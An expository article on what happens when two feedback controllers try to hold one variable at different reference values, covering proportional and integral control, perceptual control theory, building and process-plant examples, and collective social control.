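# Conflict between control systems that hold one variable to different goals

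## How a single feedback controller works

A feedback controller is anything that senses a variable, compares it with a goal value and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat is one, and so is a driver keeping a car in its lane. Sometimes two controllers act on the same variable and try to hold it to different values. Each then counteracts the other, and together they can use far more effort than either would need alone. Control engineers encounter this problem in shared machinery, economists study it in games between policymakers, and one school of psychology attributes much mental distress to it. This section describes how a controller behaves alone, which helps explain why the conflict happens.

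### Once round the loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a thermostat controlling a gas furnace in a house one morning. It is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55. At 6 a.m. the setting rises to 65. The thermostat senses the room temperature, compares it with 65 and opens the gas valve because the room is too cold. The furnace delivers heat faster than the house loses it, so the room warms. The thermostat keeps sensing the temperature and shuts the furnace off a little above 65. The room then cools, and the furnace lights again a little below 65. The temperature cycles around 65 for as long as the setting stays there.

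The room temperature here is the *controlled variable*, the quantity a controller senses and acts to hold steady. The setting of 65 is the *reference value*, the value the controller is set to maintain (engineers also say "set point", and economists "target value"). The *error* is the reference value minus the sensed value. The controller responds to an error by acting on the variable, and the size of that action is its *effort*. A *disturbance* is anything else that influences the variable, such as heat leaking through the walls, an open door, or a roomful of guests.

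### The arithmetic

A furnace that is either on or off makes for untidy mathematics. It is easier to work with a controller that can vary its effort smoothly, and the simplest model of one needs two equations. The first describes the world:

v = u + d

Here v is the controlled variable, u is the controller's output and d is the sum of all disturbances. Units are chosen so that one unit of output moves v by one unit. A negative u pushes v down, as an air conditioner does to temperature, and the effort is then the size of that push. If the controller does nothing, v equals d.

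The second equation describes the controller:

u = G(r − v)

The reference value is r, so the term in brackets is the error. G is the *gain*, the amount of effort the controller produces per unit of error. Engineers call this rule proportional control because doubling the error doubles the effort.

Each equation needs the other's answer: the variable depends on the effort, and the effort depends on the variable. That circle is the feedback loop, and solving the two equations together deals with it. Putting the second into the first gives v = G(r − v) + d. Collecting the terms in v gives v(1 + G) = Gr + d, and so

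v = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the reference value is 10 and nothing disturbs v. With a gain of 1, v settles at 5, halfway to the goal. With a gain of 100, it settles at 1000/101, or about 9.9, and an output of about 9.9 holds it there. If a disturbance of 20 is then added, v would move by 20 without a controller. With a gain of 100, it moves by 20/101, or about 0.2, because the output changes from about +9.9 to about −9.9 and cancels nearly all of the disturbance.

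| Gain | v, no disturbance | Output u | v, disturbance of 20 | Output u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 | −5 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 10.91 | −9.09 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 9.90 | 10.10 | −9.90 |

The formula also means that the controller moves the variable a fraction G/(1 + G) of the way from where it would otherwise sit to the reference value. At high gain that fraction is close to 1, and the effort is close to the distance the controller has to cover, so raising the gain further adds almost no effort. Raising the gain to 1,000 would increase the effort of the undisturbed controller in the table only from 9.90 to 9.99. This stops being true once a second controller pulls the other way.

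The model leaves out time. Real variables take a while to respond, so a controller with a high gain reacts strongly to a situation that has already changed. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulated proportional control of a process that responds with a lag. For a goal of 1, the leftover errors were 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 at gains of 1, 2 and 5, as the formula above predicts. But the variable also oscillated more as the gain rose, and at a gain of 8 the system became unstable. A public-address system squeals when its volume is too high for the same reason. With a high gain, the controller also passes errors in its sensor on to the variable, as the textbook chapter *PID Control* shows using nearly the same static model. The gain of 100 used here keeps the arithmetic simple, but many real loops could not run at it.

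### Integral action

Unless the disturbance already holds the variable at the reference value, a proportional controller always stops a little short of it, because the controller's effort comes only from error. If the variable in the table reached exactly 10, the error and the effort would both be zero, and the variable would start falling back.

Under *integral action*, a controller keeps changing its output for as long as any error remains. The output u changes at the rate k(r − v), where k sets how fast the controller adjusts. A crude version adds half the current error to the output at every step. With a reference value of 10 and no disturbance, the output starts at 0 and goes to 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.375 and so on towards 10, and the variable rises with it. If a disturbance of 20 then arrives, the output gradually falls to −10 and the variable returns to 10.

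Integral action leaves no error once the system settles, because the effort is then constant and any remaining error, however small, would still be changing it. Åström and Murray point out that this holds even when the process is not linear. However, no theorem guarantees that the system will settle, and an integral gain that is too high makes the variable oscillate, just as a high proportional gain does.

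James Clerk Maxwell distinguished the two rules in 1868, when he analysed the speed regulators of steam engines. According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, he called machines "moderators" if their correcting force was proportional to the error in speed, and reserved "governors" for those that added an integral term. Industry has since settled on using both terms together. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers used proportional and integral terms. Another 3.7% added a third term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

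Both rules assume that the controller can produce whatever effort they require, but every real controller has an *output limit*, the greatest effort it can produce. A valve, for example, can open only so far. A controller working at its limit is *saturated*. If the controller in the table has a limit of 8, it holds the variable at 8, although the rule requires an output of 200. A disturbance of −3 then lowers the variable by the full 3, to 5, because the controller's output no longer depends on the error.

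When an actuator reaches its limit, integral action can cause a problem called windup. The error persists, so the integral term keeps growing even though the actuator can't deliver more output. In a cruise-control simulation by Åström and Murray, a car slows on a steep slope even with its throttle fully open. About 20 seconds later the car is back at the right speed, but the integral term has grown so large that the commanded throttle is still above its maximum. The car overshoots and takes roughly another 15 seconds to settle. Designers prevent this by feeding the difference between the commanded and actual output back into the integral term, so that it stops growing once the actuator reaches its limit.

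### Why the cause of a disturbance does not matter

Neither rule contains d. The controller uses only the reference value and the sensed value, so it would act the same way whether a cold wind or an open window had chilled the room.

The cruise-control example in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* shows how much it helps a controller to sense its variable. It assumes that each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. The simplest controller ignores the speedometer and sets the throttle, in degrees, to the desired speed divided by ten. This works perfectly on a level road, but on a 1% grade a car set to 65 mph does 60. To correct that, the designer would have to measure the slope, then the headwind, then the luggage. A feedback controller instead reads the speedometer and applies 10 degrees of throttle for each mph of error, which gives a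 loop gain of 100. The same hill then slows the car by only about 0.05 mph, although on a level road the car now runs at about 64.4 mph. *Physical AI* (2026) draws the general lesson that feedback is most useful where the model of the world is incomplete.

In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, the control engineer William T. Powers (1993) described a boiler attendant acting as the controller, with orders to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch by adjusting the burner. The pressure may drop because someone in another building has switched on a steam-driven machine, the fuel has become poorer, or the blower has slowed. The attendant sees none of these causes but can still maintain the pressure by watching the gauge and turning the burner up when the needle falls.

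A second controller acting on the same variable also enters the first one's equations through d, as the weather does, but unlike the weather, it counteracts the changes the first controller makes to the variable.

### Powers and perceptual control theory

A feedback controller holds steady what it senses, which may differ from what its owner cares about. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch was dangerously hot.

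Powers (1926–2013) built a psychology on this property. He had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War (Mansell and Carey, 2015, *A perceptual control revolution?*), and in 1960 he and two colleagues published a feedback theory of human behaviour, later named perceptual control theory. Its central claim is that organisms act to control what they perceive. A person varies their actions, often without noticing, to keep a perception at a reference value set inside the person. In the full theory, controllers form a hierarchy, and those at one level act by setting the reference values of those below. Powers also began the study of conflict in these terms, having seen that two control systems can have different reference values for the same perception.

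In his best-known experiments, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in a chosen state while a computer pushed it at random. Mansell and Carey report that joystick movements correlated little with the cursor's position but highly with the computer's pushes, which the participants could not see directly. The model above predicts this. At a gain of 100, a disturbance of 20 shifts the variable by 0.2 and the output by 19.8, so the output nearly cancels the disturbance and the variable hardly moves. To an onlooker, the disturbance looks like a stimulus and the action looks like a response to it. Powers, Abbott and colleagues call this the "behavioral illusion" in *Perceptual Control Theory*.

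That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because anyone who holds the cursor still must be cancelling the pushes, by whatever mechanism. A harder test is whether a model also reproduces the person's mistakes. In one tracking run that Powers and colleagues describe, the person's error was 10% of the range over which the target moved, and a feedback model with a delay of about 133 milliseconds stayed within 3.6% of the person's movements. Without the delay, the mismatch rose to 6%. In a recent experiment, Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, trained 14 honey bees to feed at a target and then blew air at them from a small fan, and 13 of the 14 landed on every trial. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the tracking run because it would fit almost any theory in which bees steer towards food.

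The theory has always been a minority position, as Powers acknowledged. He noted that psychologists object to its break with the usual ways of explaining behaviour, and engineers to its unfamiliar way of drawing a control system. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected that people not only reduce discrepancies but also create them, by taking on new and harder goals. The hierarchy offers a partial answer, since a higher controller can raise the reference value of a lower one, but it doesn't explain where the highest reference values come from. Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, describes answering the 2003 paper with a full-length review and then answering a further critique in 2012.

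According to *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, theoretical work has shown that feedback alone cannot produce fast, coordinated arm movements, because the body's feedback loops are slow and their gains small. The tracking results do not settle this, because people have time to correct their movements when following a target on a screen but may not during a quick reach.

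Regardless of how these arguments are resolved, the algebra of conflict applies when two systems sense a variable, compare it with a reference value and act on the error. Thermostats and cruise controls are built to do this. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do it too, and how much of the time.

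## When two controllers are in conflict, and when they are not

In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, Powers defined two control systems as being in conflict when they attempt to control "the same quantity, but with respect to two different reference levels" (quoted in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems*, a 2013 blog post about the book). Neither system can correct its own error without causing an error in the other, so their outputs have to push the quantity in opposite directions.

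His example was two people who arrive at a swinging door at the same time from opposite sides and push. Each sees the door going the wrong way, or not moving, and pushes harder, whereas two rocks that rolled into each other would just stop.

These people are in conflict only if three things are true: they are acting on the same variable, the position of the door; no position suits them both; and each is making an effort that would move the door if the other let go. If any of these stops being true, the conflict ends. With a door each, both people walk through. If one only wants to hold the door open for the other, a single position suits both. If one is carrying a tray and can't push, she may still want the door to swing the other way, but it moves freely for the person who pushes.

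When two people push equally hard on opposite sides of a door, it stays still, and an onlooker might think that neither push matters. The right test of their effort is therefore what happens when one of them lets go. If the door is locked, the other person notices no difference, because each of them is struggling with the lock.

A conflict can also end because one controller runs out of effort. Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad (2025), in *Split parallel control*, simulated two controllers that acted on one variable through separate valves, with reference values of 50 and 52. For a while the variable stayed at 51 as one valve closed and the other opened, which plant engineers call "fighting". Once the closing valve was completely shut, its controller could do nothing more to lower the variable, and the other controller brought it to 52, which left the first controller 2 away from its reference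 value.

A temporary conflict can be useful. Skogestad (2026) simulated a tank that separates gas from liquid in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*. One controller used a compressor to hold the pressure at 70 bar, and another used the feed valve to hold it at 71. When the operator asked for more feed, the two controllers opposed each other for a time and the pressure stayed near 70.5 bar. Without the feed-valve controller, the flow rose much faster, but the pressure climbed to almost 73 bar before coming back down.

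### Heaters and coolers

A heater set to 20 °C and a cooler set to 25 °C never conflict, because each can push the temperature in only one direction. The heater's effort is G(20 − v) while the room temperature v is below 20 and zero above that. The cooler's effort is zero until the room passes 25. Read literally, Powers's definition would still count them as in conflict, because they act on one temperature and have different reference values. Swapping the two settings would make the units oppose each other at every temperature between 20 and 25.

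| Room temperature | Heater at 20, cooler at 25 | Heater at 25, cooler at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | heater runs | heater runs |
| 22 °C | neither runs | both run |
| 27 °C | cooler runs | cooler runs |

With the settings swapped, the heater warms a cold room into the range between 20 and 25, and the cooler brings a hot room down into it. Once the room is in that range, both run indefinitely.

A heater's setting works as a floor and a cooler's as a ceiling. If the floor is below the ceiling, any temperature between them suits both units, but if it is above, no temperature does. Controllers are therefore in conflict when no value is acceptable to all of them, and a difference in their reference values isn't enough to show this. In *Theories of Conflict*, the peace researcher Galtung used a similar definition for people and groups, in which a conflict exists when the parties can't achieve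 any combination of results they would accept.

The swapped settings occur in real buildings. Ellis (2019), an engineer who checks building controls, considers an operator who sets the heating to 74°F and the cooling to 72°F in her column *Control Freak*. Both valves would open fully, and the room would be unlikely to reach either temperature. She wrote the column after finding adjustable settings of this kind on a fairly new control system. National Research Council Canada publishes a building-code provision meant to make simultaneous heating and cooling less likely.

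Data centres have had the same trouble with humidity. *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (Sorell and Herrlin, 2017) reports that it was not uncommon for one air conditioner to dry the air of a computer room while another moistened it, and compares this to controlling a car's speed by pressing the brake and the accelerator together. Sometimes the units conflict only because their sensors differ. ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments* describes this as "CRAC fighting" between neighbouring computer-room air conditioners.

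### Different variables, one means of action

Two controllers can conflict even when they sense different variables. In another of Skogestad's examples, a single fan ventilates a barn with 80 cows. The carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature above 5 °C. More air removes carbon dioxide but also heat.

The numbers in Skogestad's model are enough to work out which fan speeds each limit allows. The carbon dioxide limit requires at least 46% of full speed, whatever the weather. When it is 0 °C outside, the temperature limit allows up to 77%, so any speed from 46% to 77% satisfies both. Below about −2.8 °C, no speed does. At −10 °C the temperature limit allows no more than 18%, and the barn is in the same position as a room whose heater and cooler settings are the wrong way round, with fan speed as the shared variable. The cold weather has made the two goals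 incompatible without anyone changing a setting.

Adding a second actuator can help. Skogestad adds a 50-kilowatt heater with a reference value of 4 °C. At −5 °C outside, the heater holds the barn at 4 °C on about a quarter of its power while the fan keeps the carbon dioxide at 1,000. At −10 °C, the heater runs at full power, but the barn still cools to 2.6 °C. Skogestad's scheme lets only one controller drive the fan at a time, so the controllers don't work against each other, but on a cold enough day one of the two goals can't be met.

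Chemical plants have similar restrictions. *Simulation and optimal control of the Williams-Otto process using Pyomo* (2020) concerns a standard simulated reactor. An engineer who runs two of its controllers at once can't choose both reference values freely, because the reactor can't reach every pair of values.

Controllers can share a process without conflict. *Distributed Feedback Control of Multi-Channel Linear Systems* (2019) considers a process with many agents, each sensing its own output and applying integral action to it. Any linear control scheme that stabilises the whole system brings every output to its own reference value, as integral action does for a single controller. No scheme could do this if two agents sensed the same output but had different reference values, because at least one error would always remain.

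Some systems reach all their goals but waste a lot of energy doing so. UC Davis' *Thermostat Wars* describes office buildings in which one air handler supplies many zones. If the occupants of one zone set their thermostat very low, the handler sends colder air to every zone, and the other zones have to use energy to reheat it. Each zone can still have the temperature its occupants chose, so this isn't a conflict in the strict sense.

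### Partial conflict

Richard Marken, a human-factors engineer and former psychology professor, tried to measure how close two controllers are to conflict. Marken (1992), in *Conflict and Control*, described a tracking task in which a person used a mouse to keep a cursor on a fixed target. With an ordinary mouse, sideways movement controls the cursor's horizontal position and forward movement controls its vertical position. Marken mixed the two:

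x = a1·h + b1·v

y = a2·h + b2·v

Here x and y are the position of the cursor, h and v are the horizontal and vertical position of the mouse (v is no longer the controlled variable of the earlier equations), and a1, a2, b1 and b2 are numbers that the experimenter chooses. If the determinant D = a1·b2 − a2·b1 is not zero, each target has exactly one mouse position that reaches it. If b1 and a2 are zero, this is an ordinary mouse. If b1 and b2 are zero, only h has any effect, and a single movement can't achieve the goals for both x and y unless those goals happen to be in the ratio a1 to a2. In this case D is zero and the two goals are in full conflict. Marken used D to measure the cases in between, with a small D meaning that the two goals were close to conflict.

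He expected D not to matter as long as it wasn't zero, since the right mouse position would still exist. But when he added continuously changing disturbances to x and y, the person's error grew as D fell. He then ran a model with two independent controllers, one for x and one for y. The model's error grew in the same way, and its mouse movements almost exactly matched the person's. Without the continuously changing disturbances, both the person and the model found the target even when D was small.

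Suppose, for example, that a1 and b2 are 1 and that b1 and a2 are 0.9, so D is 0.19. One controller corrects x by moving h, the other corrects y by moving v, and a disturbance adds 10 to x. The x controller lowers h by 10. That also lowers y by 9, so the y controller raises v by 9, which pushes x back up by 8.1. The x controller then lowers h by another 8.1, and so on. The corrections to h add up to 10 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 53, whereas with an ordinary mouse, a correction of 10 would have been enough. Each round is smaller than the last, so the controllers cancel a constant disturbance, but they never catch up with one that keeps changing.

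Marken posted this informal report to a mailing list for people interested in Powers's theory a few days after starting the work. It describes one subject and gives neither error figures nor the coefficients he used. The coefficients matter because D also depends on how sensitive the mouse is. If a1 and b2 are 0.1 and the other two are zero, D is only 0.01, yet the two controllers don't disturb each other. The person has to move the mouse further, which could make control worse for an unrelated reason. Dividing D by the lengths of the two rows, √(a1² + b1²) and √(a2² + b2²), would remove this effect. The result is 1 for the insensitive mouse and about 0.1 for the worked example, so the example with more conflict gets the lower value, as it should.

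Still, the model's behaviour follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the human data. Marken concluded from it that two excellent controllers close to conflict can perform as badly as two poor ones, and that the results look alike from outside. If this happened inside a person, training would help with poor controllers, but a person whose controllers were nearly in conflict would need a way to change what those controllers were controlling. The problem might also stay hidden while the person's circumstances were steady.

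### Wanting as much as possible

Some goals, such as producing as much as possible, don't specify a value. Skogestad shows how to give an ordinary control system such a goal. An operator who wants maximum production enters infinity as the desired opening of the feed valve, and the valve then opens all the way unless another controller limits it.

An agent with this kind of goal acts like a controller whose reference value is out of reach. Under the rule u = G(r − v), with a reference value of 1,000 and a variable that never gets far from 10, the error is about 990. If the variable doubles to 20, the error falls only to 980, so the effort hardly changes. A real controller with an output limit below that effort would always push at its limit. Such a controller therefore conflicts with any controller that acts to hold the variable at a moderate value, and moving the variable slightly its way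 does not change how hard it pushes. Two such agents that push in the same direction do not conflict over that variable.

### Conflict inside one person

Controllers within one person can also conflict, because in Powers's hierarchy two higher controllers can set incompatible goals for the same lower one. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* illustrates the effect with a game of hot and cold. John calls out "warmer" or "colder" to guide a blindfolded Harry to a red ball, while Frank does the same for a green ball on the other side of the room. Harry can follow one of them to a ball if he can tell the voices apart, but otherwise the instructions are useless to him.

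*Introduction to Modern Psychology* (Robertson and Powers, 1990), a textbook based on the theory, describes a real case of a woman who wanted both to be thin and to be her own boss. The book traces the second wish to bullying by her parents. When her weight worried her, she asked friends to tell her if they saw her overeating. When they told her, she felt that they were dominating her and ate in defiance. Once she noticed this and stopped, she came closer to being thin, but the feeling that others were running her life gradually returned, so her weight went up and down.

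The story has a recognisable structure, in which one activity, eating, has to serve two goals. But it is weak evidence, because the book infers the two goals from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Her behaviour also swung back and forth, as if each goal took over in turn, whereas in the simple model two steady controllers with opposite goals tend to hold a variable still somewhere in between.

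Robertson and Powers interpret some older animal experiments the same way. The psychologist Edward Tolman offered animals two paths to a food box. Before they knew which path was shorter, they would sometimes start towards one, hesitate and turn towards the other, several times. Robertson and Powers take this to be a conflict between two incompatible reference values for the direction of movement. That is possible, but an animal that was only comparing the paths, as Tolman thought, would behave in much the same way.

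Powers regarded inner conflict as the most serious malfunction of the brain short of physical damage, and a common one even in people who seem well. He argued that conflict disables both systems, and that it does more harm when they control well. He reached this view largely by thinking through his model.

### Rivalry, poor tuning and disagreement

People also use "conflict" for situations that don't meet the three conditions, such as rivalry over something that can be divided. Two farms that pump from the same well both lower the water level, so their effects on it are not opposed, and each can take what it needs while there is enough water. Williams (1993), in *Closed Loop*, printed an exchange in which Marken treated economic competition as conflict, because companies have to keep improving their products or see their market share fall far below its reference value. Marken is right about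 two companies that each aim for 60% of a market, since the shares can't add up to more than 100%. But if each aims to sell 1,000 units a month and customers will buy 2,000, both can succeed.

Controllers with the same goal can also waste energy by counteracting each other. Ellis describes a room where the heating and cooling are both set to 72°F. The heating overshoots and its valve closes, then the cooling valve opens, the cooling undershoots, and the cycle repeats. The room stays near 72°F, but the valves wear out and the energy bill is high. Since both units have the same setpoint, the fault lies in how they respond to overshoot.

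Forsman and colleagues found a related problem in controllers that push the same way. In one simulation, each loop had a gain margin of only 1.31, meaning that its gain could rise by a factor of 1.31 before the loop became unstable. A controller working alone is stable at that margin, but two identical controllers working together double the gain. With reference values of 50 and 51, the pair oscillated indefinitely. With 50 and 52, the oscillation died out because one valve reached its limit, which left the other controller working alone. Since moving the goals further apart stopped the oscillation, the difference between them can't have caused it. Forsman and colleagues recommend a gain margin of at least 2 for each loop. Tuning of this kind can stop an oscillation, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between incompatible reference values.

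Disagreement without action isn't conflict either. Galtung's short definition of conflict is "Actors in Pursuit of Incompatible Goals", which requires the actors to act on their goals. One colleague may prefer the office at 20 °C and another at 24 °C for years, but if neither adjusts the thermostat, neither has to counteract the other.

People can also agree in words and conflict in practice. In the *Closed Loop* exchange, Powers gave the example of "helping the poor". People who share that standard can mean different things by it, or they can agree on the meaning but have different reference values for how much help is enough. They may discover this only when they have to decide who gets the money.

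## Where the shared variable settles and what it costs to hold it there

The single-controller model needs only one more term to describe a conflict. Two controllers now act on the variable, and their outputs add:

v = u1 + u2 + d

Each follows the same proportional rule as before, with its own gain and its own reference value:

u1 = G1(r1 − v)

u2 = G2(r2 − v)

Putting both rules into the equation for v gives v = G1(r1 − v) + G2(r2 − v) + d. Collecting the terms in v gives v(1 + G1 + G2) = G1r1 + G2r2 + d, and so

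v = (G1r1 + G2r2 + d)/(1 + G1 + G2)

The shared variable v settles at a weighted average of r1, r2 and d. The reference values r1 and r2 are weighted by their controllers' gains, G1 and G2, and d, the value v would have if neither controller acted, has a weight of 1. When the gains are high, d has little effect, and v lies between the two reference values, closer to that of the controller with the higher gain.

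### The other controller as a disturbance

Controller 1's rule contains r1 and v but not u2, the other controller's output. So u2 affects controller 1 only through v, and u2 adds to v exactly as d does.

Suppose that r1 is 10, r2 is −10, nothing else disturbs v, both gains are 1 and the controllers adjust in turn, starting with controller 1. Controller 1 brings v to 5 with an output of 5. Controller 2 then has an error of −15, and its output settles at −7.5, which lowers v to −2.5. For controller 1 this is a disturbance of −7.5, so it raises its output to 8.75 and v rises to 1.25. Controller 2's next output is about −9.4, and controller 1's is about 9.7. The outputs approach −10 and 10 while v approaches 0, although each controller is only cancelling part of the disturbance from the other.

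At a gain of 100 the same exchange starts just as mildly, with outputs of about 10, −20 and 29, but it takes 70 turns to reach 500 and the outputs stop growing only near 1,000. (With integral action they would not stop there.)

Controller 2's response also makes controller 1's output less effective. When controller 1 is alone, one more unit of its output moves v by 1. If controller 2 has a gain of 100, it cancels nearly all of that unit, and v moves by only 1/101. Even with a gain of 100, controller 1 then does no better than a lone controller with a gain of about 1, which moves its variable only halfway to its goal. In this case, controller 1 moves v to 0 from the −9.9 where it would otherwise settle.

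### The cost

The table keeps the reference values of 10 and −10, with no disturbance.

| G1 | G2 | v | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no second controller | 9.90 | 9.90 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.11 | 189 | −181 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.79 | 208 | −198 |

When the gains are equal, v is 0, each error is 10 in size and each effort is ten times the gain. Two controllers with gains of 100 therefore exert 2,000 units of effort between them to keep v where it would be if both were switched off. Each controller here exerts 1 + G times the effort it would exert alone, or twice as much at a gain of 1 and 101 times as much at a gain of 100. This arithmetic underlies Powers's view that conflict does more harm when the conflicting systems control well.

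With gains of 100 and 10, v settles at 900/111, or about 8.1. The controller with more gain gets v fairly close to its reference value, but its effort of 189 is about nineteen times the 9.9 it would need alone. Of those 189 units, 181 cancel the other controller's output. In *Social Control* (Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues, 1992), a discussion among followers of Powers's theory, Marken called this kind of winning "a fool's paradise" because the loser never really goes away. In the model, the loser keeps pushing, so v stays at 8.1 only while the winner keeps up its effort.

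At high gains each effort is roughly

(r1 − r2) × G1G2/(G1 + G2)

The fraction is always smaller than the lower of the two gains, so the lower gain limits the wasted effort on both sides. As long as controller 2 keeps its gain at 10, controller 1's effort can't exceed 210, however high its gain. In the table, raising controller 1's gain from 100 to 1,000 adds only 19 units to its effort and brings v 1.7 closer to its goal. But controller 2 could bring v back to 0 by raising its gain to 1,000 too, and then each effort would be 10,000. If both keep raising their gains, the effort has no upper bound in this model.

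The effort also depends on how far apart the reference values are, and when the controllers are sensitive, even a small gap increases it greatly. Two controllers with gains of 100 and the same reference value of 10 each produce an output of about 5, and v settles at 9.95, slightly closer to the goal than either would get it alone. If one reference value becomes 10.5 and the other 9.5, v stays at 9.95, but the outputs become about 55 and −45, so the total effort rises from 10 to 100. Two sensors whose readings differ by 1 would have the same effect, as with the neighbouring air conditioners in a computer room.

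Two controllers can have equal control of v with unequal effort if one has better leverage. A person who pushes a door at its outer edge needs less force than someone pushing back near the hinge. Suppose controller 1 has a gain of 50 and each unit of its output moves v by 2, while controller 2 has a gain of 100 and each unit of its output moves v by 1. Then v still settles at 0, with controller 1 exerting an effort of 500 and controller 2 an effort of 1,000.

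A standoff takes little effort to maintain if neither side reacts strongly to its error, even if the error is large. In the 1992 discussion, Marken said that he earned less than he wanted at his job, that his employer probably got less work than it wanted, and that both were willing to accept a little error. If the shared variable is the pay for a given amount of work, this resembles a conflict between two controllers with low gain. With gains of 0.1, the two controllers in the table would still each be 10 away from their goals, but each would use an effort of only 1.

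### The stalemate value

The value between the two reference values at which v settles is the *stalemate value*. Perceptual control theory calls it a "virtual reference level", and the reason becomes clear when something disturbs v. Write G for the sum of the gains, G1 + G2, and R for the average of the reference values weighted by gain, (G1r1 + G2r2)/(G1 + G2). The formula for v then becomes

v = (GR + d)/(1 + G)

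This is the formula for one controller with gain G and reference value R. (Strictly, R is the virtual reference level and v stops a little short of it, as it does with any proportional controller. With gains of 100 and 10, R is 8.18 and v is 8.11.)

With both gains at 100, R is 0 and G is 200. A disturbance of 20 then moves v by 20/201, or about 0.1. It would move v by about 0.2 against a single controller with a gain of 100, so the two conflicting controllers hold the variable twice as firmly, even though they don't coordinate. The disturbance pushes v towards controller 1's reference value and away from controller 2's, so controller 1's output falls from 1,000 to 990 and controller 2's goes from −1,000 to −1,010. Their combined output therefore falls by about 20, which cancels nearly all of the disturbance.

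Neither controller has a reference value of 0, and both have an error of about 10. But an observer who pushes on v and watches it return would conclude that something is holding it at 0. Pushing on v alone could not reveal the mistake, because the two formulas are identical.

### Order, or the appearance of it

The sociologist Kent McClelland has used this result to explain how societies stay stable. At a 1993 meeting of the Control Systems Group, a society for people working on Powers's theory, he demonstrated two conflicting controllers that together held their shared variable against an outside force as a single, stronger controller would. He developed the idea for groups of people in papers published in 1994 and 2004. Many people can act on the same thing, each trying to bring it to the value they want, and together keep it steady at a value that none of them chose. No one has to be in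 charge, and the opposition between them helps to produce the stability. McClelland calls this collective control, and on his Grinnell College web page he traces social and cultural structures to it.

McClelland attributes order to aligned goals as well as to conflict. Powers (1993), in *On Kent McClelland's paper about social power*, discussed the 1994 paper with him before it appeared. McClelland wrote there that the members of an organisation have to keep their goals actively aligned for its rules to last. The model covers this case too. When reference values agree, the gains still add up, and the participants share the effort instead of cancelling each other's.

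Marken interprets the same behaviour differently in *Social Control* (2021), a chapter of *The Study of Living Control Systems*. He warns that a variable in a conflict can appear controlled when it isn't, and says researchers should distinguish such "virtual controlled variables" from those a group actually controls.

Powers had offered a criterion for this in the 1992 discussion. If A controls B, then A changes its action to cancel any disturbance to B, and A also determines the state in which B stays. The two opponents cancel disturbances very well, but neither determines that v stays at 0, since that value depends on both gains and both reference values. Under the definition of a controller used here, Marken is right, because nothing senses v, compares it with 0 and acts on the difference. McClelland's explanation can still hold, because it requires only that the variable resist disturbances,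 which it does whether or not the cause is called a controller.

The difference between a standoff at 0 and a single controller with a reference value of 0 matters for predicting what happens next. With no disturbance, the single controller makes no effort. Marken credited the behaviourist B. F. Skinner with understanding that you can find a reference value by looking for the state that nobody tries to change. In the standoff, each side is trying to change the state with an effort of 1,000, so someone who can measure the two efforts separately can tell the cases apart.

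The two cases also differ in how v responds to a change in a controller. If a single controller at 0 loses half its gain, v stays at 0. If controller 2 in the standoff loses half its gain, v moves to 3.3, more than thirty times as far as the disturbance of 20 moved it. If controller 2 shuts off, v goes to 9.9. If neither controller could produce an effort above 500, both would be saturated whenever v was between −5 and 5, and a disturbance within that range would move v by its full amount.

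A social arrangement that opposed efforts keep in place should resist outside shocks but change abruptly when one side weakens, which makes its stability hard to rely on. The parties must also keep up their efforts continuously, and none of them gets the result it wants. Marken's example in 1993 was the American war on drugs, in which one side acts to bring drug use to zero and the other to keep using. If drug use stayed steady for years under such pressure, McClelland's model could explain why, but Marken would count the steadiness as a sign that neither side can control what it wants to.

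Martin Taylor's *Conflict, Belief, Standards* (1993) gives a reason to doubt that much social stability is of this kind. Taylor argued that people whose errors stay large will eventually change how they behave, by trial and error. Customs that cause a lot of conflict therefore tend to break up, and those that last mostly let people get what they want without much opposition. On this account, a standoff at 0 with both errors at 10 should not last unless something stops the people in it from changing their goals or giving up.

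Some stability needs no continuing effort from either side. Powers gave the example of roads in his exchange with McClelland. The people who built a road determined which places drivers can easily reach, but nobody has to keep acting on the drivers afterward. He called such arrangements contingencies because they link an action to a consequence and let each person decide whether to act. Some contingencies do depend on people, as a speed limit depends on police officers who are willing to enforce it. McClelland agreed that contingencies belonged in his account.

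An institution could therefore have stayed the same for decades because of opposed efforts, agreement or the way people built the world around it, and its steadiness alone can't show which. To make a case for conflict, a researcher would have to show that people are working to move it in both directions and that it shifts when one side's effort drops. For example, if a minimum wage has barely moved because unions and employers' groups lobby against each other, it should move soon after either lobby runs out of money, and by much more than it ever moved in a recession. The model doesn't provide that evidence, however many simulated controllers it includes.

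### Two people, one cursor

The psychologist Tom Bourbon studied the same kind of interaction in the laboratory. His *Invitation to the Dance* (1990) compared one person controlling a cursor with one handle, one person using two handles, and two people using two handles. He reported that control theory accurately predicted the results. He also showed that two people who each intend a different outcome can produce a coordinated result, as can one person who intends two outcomes at once. The coordination may then be an unintended consequence, like the value of 0 in the model.

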